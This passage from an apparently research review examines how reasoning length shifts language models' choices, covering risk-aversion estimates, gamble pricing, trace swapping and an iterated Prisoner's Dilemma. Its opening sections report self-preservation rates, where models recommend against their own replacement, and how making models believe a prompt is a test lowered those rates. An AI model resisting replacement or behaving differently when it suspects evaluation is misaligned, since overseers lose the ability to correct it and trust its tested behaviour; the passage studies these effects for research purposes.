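The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to make them more or less likely to treat the prompt as a test. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, encouraging this belief lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it left the rate almost unchanged at 56.2%. Without either change, only 0.8% of that model's outputs mentioned a test, so there may have been little to suppress. In the Qwen3-30B Thinking version, both changes lowered the rate, but by amounts within its usual variation.

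These results show that recognising a test can lower the rate, at least in one model. They don't show whether recognition becomes more common as reasoning gets longer, which would explain the effect of effort. Counting mentions of a test in gpt-oss-20b's traces at each effort level would be a simple first check.

### How both results can be true

Sonnet 4's answers to the survival questions and the two-role benchmark measure different things, although their results seem to point in opposite directions. Longer reasoning gives the model more room to describe an attitude when it answers the survival questions, and more room to compare the numbers it is given in the benchmark.

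The reversal rate also misses any change that affects both roles. Suppose a model with little reasoning recommends keeping the current system in 80% of runs when it plays that system and in 20% when it plays the candidate. If the two answers are independent, its self-preservation rate is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. With more reasoning, the shares rise to 90% and 70%, perhaps because the longer reasoning includes more risks of switching. The rate falls to 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, even though the model now recommends against replacement more often when it plays the current system.

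Differences between the models may also explain the results. Sonnet 4 wasn't in the benchmark's reasoning comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both papers, has only one setting in the benchmark. Testing one model on both sets of questions at the same budgets would remove this explanation.

### Measuring consistency and risk aversion separately

Buchanan and Foster come closest to separating a changed preference from changed noise. In their investment choices, a model picks between two portfolios that differ in expected return and risk. They assume that a portfolio's value to the model is

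value = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ is its standard deviation. Risk aversion, β, is the penalty for risk. Consistency, κ, is how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, so it falls as noise grows. Position bias, α, is the pull toward the option listed first.

In a robustness check, they asked four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to explain their reasoning before choosing.

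| Without → with reasoning | Consistency (κ) | Risk aversion (β) | Position bias (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.17 → 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.38 → 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.72 → 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.31 → −1.14 |

Reasoning raised consistency in all four models, though by only 4% in Gemma 2. Risk aversion fell by almost half in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. So reasoning made choices less noisy but did not shift risk aversion in the same direction across models.

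The separate estimates matter, for example, when Llama chooses between a safe portfolio (5% return, 10% standard deviation) and a risky one (12% return, 30% standard deviation). Ignoring position bias, Llama's estimates imply that it picks the risky portfolio 49% of the time without reasoning and 61% with it. If only its risk aversion had changed, the share would be 52%. If only its consistency had changed, the share would be 44%, because Llama would have followed its original leaning toward the safe portfolio more consistently. Most of the rise from 49% to 61% therefore depends on the two changes acting together, which a study that recorded only the rise would miss.

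Reasoning changes position bias substantially. If the two portfolios were equally attractive, Llama would pick the first one 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. For Qwen3, the share would fall from 58% to 24%, so its bias shifts from the first portfolio to the second. Buchanan and Foster suggest that traces may rationalise a position bias instead of correcting it.

Results from four small models are weak support for a general claim. If reasoning had no effect on consistency, all four estimates would still rise by chance one time in 16. The reasoning estimates also have no standard errors.

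Rewording the prompt changed risk aversion about as much as reasoning did. Across three wordings without reasoning, Llama's estimated risk aversion ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091 and Ministral's from 0.0043 to 0.0114. Both models' estimates with reasoning fall inside those ranges, so the new instruction may explain their apparent drop. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 showed smaller rises, and their estimates with reasoning fall just outside their own ranges.

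The appendix with the reasoning results doesn't give the number of traces sampled for each choice. If there was only one, κ might mainly measure how firmly a model repeats the conclusion it has just written, and it would not capture disagreement between traces. The appendix also compares some reasoning with none, so it can't show what happens as reasoning gets longer. Kraishan did vary the length, but the null result on cognitive biases gives no reason to expect preferences to shift in a common direction either.

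### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

The reasoning comparisons above all use models from 2025 or earlier. A larger experiment, still in draft, includes newer ones. It consists of 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings.

The design comes from 1970s psychology experiments in which people often chose a likely but modest win over an unlikely but large one, then put a higher price on the unlikely one. The models faced 28 such pairs of gambles. In separate conversations, they chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each, with ten samples per question.

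Let *c* be the share of runs that choose the safer gamble, and *v* the probability that the safer gamble gets the higher price. If the answers are paired at random, choice and price disagree with probability

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

Some of this disagreement is noise. If both shares are 50%, choice and price disagree half the time, even though neither favours either gamble. The absolute difference between *c* and *v* is the smallest disagreement that any pairing of the answers could give, so it measures a systematic conflict between choosing and pricing.

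| Average over the four models | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total disagreement | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| Remainder | 14.2 points | 3.6 points |

The remainder accounts for 10.6 of the 17.7 points by which disagreement fell. So more reasoning seems to have removed most of the disagreement that noise could explain, but only about a fifth of the systematic conflict. These figures are approximate, because with ten samples chance alone will make *c* and *v* differ somewhat.

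This design separates noise from conflict quite well, but it doesn't show which preference changed. The models might have chosen the safer gamble less often, priced it higher, or both. Publishing *c* and *v* for every pair at each setting would show which of these happened.

### Does the trace decide the answer?

A directed shift in final answers could come from the content of the traces or from how the model uses them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by giving traces written by one model to another. They used seven open reasoning models and ambiguous language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, they had answers from 100 people. The questions concern judgement rather than preference.

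The researchers measured how often a model's top answer matched the most common human answer, and how closely its probabilities matched the distribution of human answers. On one of the three question sets, the source of the trace explained 99.5% of the variance in how often the top answers matched. The model reading the trace explained 83.3% of the variance in how closely the probabilities matched, and 71.1% of the variance in how well the ranking of the options matched the human ranking.

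So the top answer depends largely on the reasoning text, while the ranking of the other answers depends largely on the model's own tendencies. Only the top answer matters for a yes-or-no preference question, which suggests that a shift between reasoning budgets would come mostly from the conclusions reached in the traces.

This is less surprising given how late in the trace the effect appears. When models read only the first 60% of a trace, its source explained 8.5% of the variance in the top answer, compared with 65.2% at 90% of the trace and 99.5% at the end. Chen and colleagues note that traces often finish with an explicit conclusion, which the model reading them can repeat. The percentages also describe a narrow range, since the models all scored between 61% and 69% on that set after reading their own traces.

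The design doesn't separate a shift from noise. It compares average scores between models and sources of traces, and takes each probability from a single trace, so it doesn't measure how much one model's answers vary when it reasons again from the start. The method would still be useful for studying preferences. If a second model read the first model's low-budget and high-budget traces and matched its acceptance rate at each budget, the cause of the shift would lie in the text of the traces.

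### Decisions sentence by sentence in a repeated game

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined decisions within reasoning traces. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 250 games of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher score in any single round, but both players score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each game lasted 30 rounds against one of five fixed strategies, which the prompt didn't reveal.

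After every sentence of a trace, the researchers asked the model for its opponent's strategy and its own next move, and recorded the probability of each answer. Changes in its belief about the opponent tended to come before changes in its planned action. The belief reached its final value a median of 29% of the way through the trace against an opponent that always defected, and 88% against one that copied the model's previous move. The planned action didn't settle until a median of 98%, so an answer forced halfway through would often be a poor predictor of the final decision.

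Longer reasoning didn't always improve the model's belief. When the model ended a round against the copying opponent with the wrong belief, it had held the right one earlier in the trace 94.6% of the time. As games went on, the model expressed less confusion in its traces whether or not its belief was correct, and wrong beliefs tended to persist.

Games against the copying opponent split into two groups over time. In one group, the model identified the opponent and learned to cooperate. In the other, it increasingly mistook the opponent for one that always defects, and its probability of defecting rose above 50%. An average over all the games would hide this split.

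The rise in defection looks like a directed shift, but the design can't show that longer reasoning caused it. Every round after the first has its own history of moves, and a history with more defections gives the model a reason to defect. The researchers also scored actions against the best response to the opponent, so their results reflect correctness as much as preference. A researcher could separate drift from a random walk by freezing the history at one round, sampling 100 traces from that prompt, and applying the variance-ratio test to the probability of defecting.
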